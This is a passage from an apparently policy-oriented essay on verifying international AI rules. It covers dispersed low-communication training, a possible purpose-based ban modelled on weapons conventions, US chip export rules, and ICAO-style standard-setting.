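In ordinary training, the chips exchange results after every step, perhaps every few seconds, which requires very fast connections. In *low-communication* training, each site trains its own copy of the model for a hundred steps or more. The sites then share their changes, average them and continue from the same point. They can also compress the changes to send less data.

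Large companies have long trained across sites they own. Google used several data centres for Gemini Ultra in 2023. Groups working over the ordinary internet have stayed much smaller. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect coordinated up to 112 H100s on three continents to train a 10-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, which is about 6 × 10²² operations. In 2026 the Covenant project announced a 72-billion-parameter model trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens:

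6 × (72 × 10⁹) × (1.1 × 10¹²) ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ operations

That is eight times as much as Prime Intellect's run but still only about a twentieth of the EU's threshold.

Hiding a training run of 10²⁶ operations in sites of 16 H100s each would take 2,000 sites running for 90 days, even if the slower links between sites didn't reduce efficiency. Each site would draw about 20 kilowatts, too little to stand out in satellite images. But training normally takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, and 16 H100s have 1,280 gigabytes in total, so each site could hold a model of at most 80 billion parameters. A larger model would have to be split between sites, which would then need to communicate much more.

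Two thousand secret sites would also need buyers, technicians and internet connections, any of which could expose the project. A run of 10²⁴ operations would need only 20 sites. Dispersed training is therefore a bigger problem for rules on medium-sized runs than for rules on the largest ones. It is also a bigger problem for inspectors who look for large buildings than for those with a complete register of chips, since a registered chip is accounted for wherever its owner puts it.

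### What a purpose ban for AI would forbid

Nuclear rules can separate most civil work from weapons work by the material involved. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) argues that AI has no equivalent. A power station can run without bomb-grade uranium or separated plutonium, and the United States has made agreements with nearly 50 countries on that basis. The article goes too far in saying that the processes for making these materials have no peaceful purpose, because some research reactors use highly enriched uranium and France recycles plutonium as reactor fuel. Still, the distinction is much clearer than any in computing, where the same chips can run a search engine, analyse medical scans or help design a weapon.

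Huang made a blunter version of this argument when he called it "stupid" to compare Nvidia's chips to atomic bombs, since a billion people have the chips. Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang slams 'stupid' analogy comparing GPUs to nuclear weapons* reports that he was arguing against export controls, which Nvidia has a financial interest in opposing. Most of those people own graphics cards for games, and no serious proposal would have inspectors count those cards. But even the large data centres that inspectors would visit mostly do ordinary work.

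The chemical and biological weapons conventions deal with materials that have many uses by banning them for certain purposes. A similar clause for AI might forbid training or running models "of types and at scales" that have no peaceful justification. It would cover future methods without amendment, as the ban on chemical weapons covered Novichoks, but it would have three problems.

The clause would add little for the worst weapons, because a government that develops a nerve agent for war already violates the Chemical Weapons Convention, with or without AI. It would matter more for uses such as cyberattacks on power grids. Armed forces openly use AI for intelligence and logistics, so governments would be unlikely to accept a ban on all military purposes and would have to agree on a list of forbidden ones.

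It would also miss accidents, since a company could lose control of a powerful model that it had trained to cure diseases. The Biological Weapons Convention has the same gap with mirror bacteria. To close that gap for AI, negotiators would need a rule about the model itself, for instance that its developer must be able to shut it down, and someone would then have to test each model.

Finally, inspectors could rarely infer the purpose of computing power from its amount, as they could from tonnes of nerve agent. A company with a billion customers can justify almost any number of chips.

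Cloud companies and developers of closed models could help verify such a clause, since the companies know who their customers are and the developers can monitor what people ask. An international inspector could audit both, or rerun part of a training job to confirm that the declared data produced the declared model. That would expose a false declaration but not a hostile intention, because a model trained on proteins might serve either a vaccine laboratory or a toxin programme. Nobody can check how an open-weight model is used on a private computer.

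The November rule shows how regulators handle this. Its stated aim, quoted by Johnson (2026) in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, is to make it harder for companies in certain countries "to train advanced SI models" ("SI" is the administration's abbreviation for super intelligence). But the licence requirement depends mainly on where the customer has its headquarters and how much computing power it gets. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, reports that the rule makes one exception based on use, for the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies. A data centre that relies on the exception will have to satisfy itself that a customer renting chips for a recommendation system isn't using them to train a language model.

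### Aviation and telecommunications standards

Horowitz and Kahn's last objection is that AI's strategic value grows gradually as the technology improves, like that of engines or electricity. A country either has a nuclear weapon or doesn't, and having even a crude one changes how other countries treat it. Safeguards are designed to prevent a country from getting its first bomb, and AI has no obvious equivalent threshold. Horowitz and Kahn allow that superintelligence might create one by giving its inventor a lasting lead, but they consider the concept ambiguous and unproven.

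This is a good argument against copying the NPT's division between states that have the weapon and states that don't. It is weaker against limits in general, since the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile numbers even though each additional missile added only a little to their power. Continuous value also makes imperfect controls more worthwhile, because a rule that only halves a rival's computing power still achieves something.

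Horowitz and Kahn would rather build on bodies that set standards for widely available technology, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the International Telecommunication Union. Their procedures answer the pacing objection well. ICAO's Council can adopt a technical standard by a two-thirds vote, and the standard takes effect unless a majority of member states object. A country that can't comply has to tell the others.

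Countries mostly follow such standards because they benefit from doing so. An airline wants permission to land abroad, and a broadcaster doesn't want interference from its neighbours. AI developers might accept common tests for similar reasons if hospitals and banks refused to buy models that hadn't passed. A government that trains a model in secret for its own use doesn't need customers, so it would lack this incentive. Aviation standards have a similar gap, because the convention that created ICAO does not apply to military aircraft.
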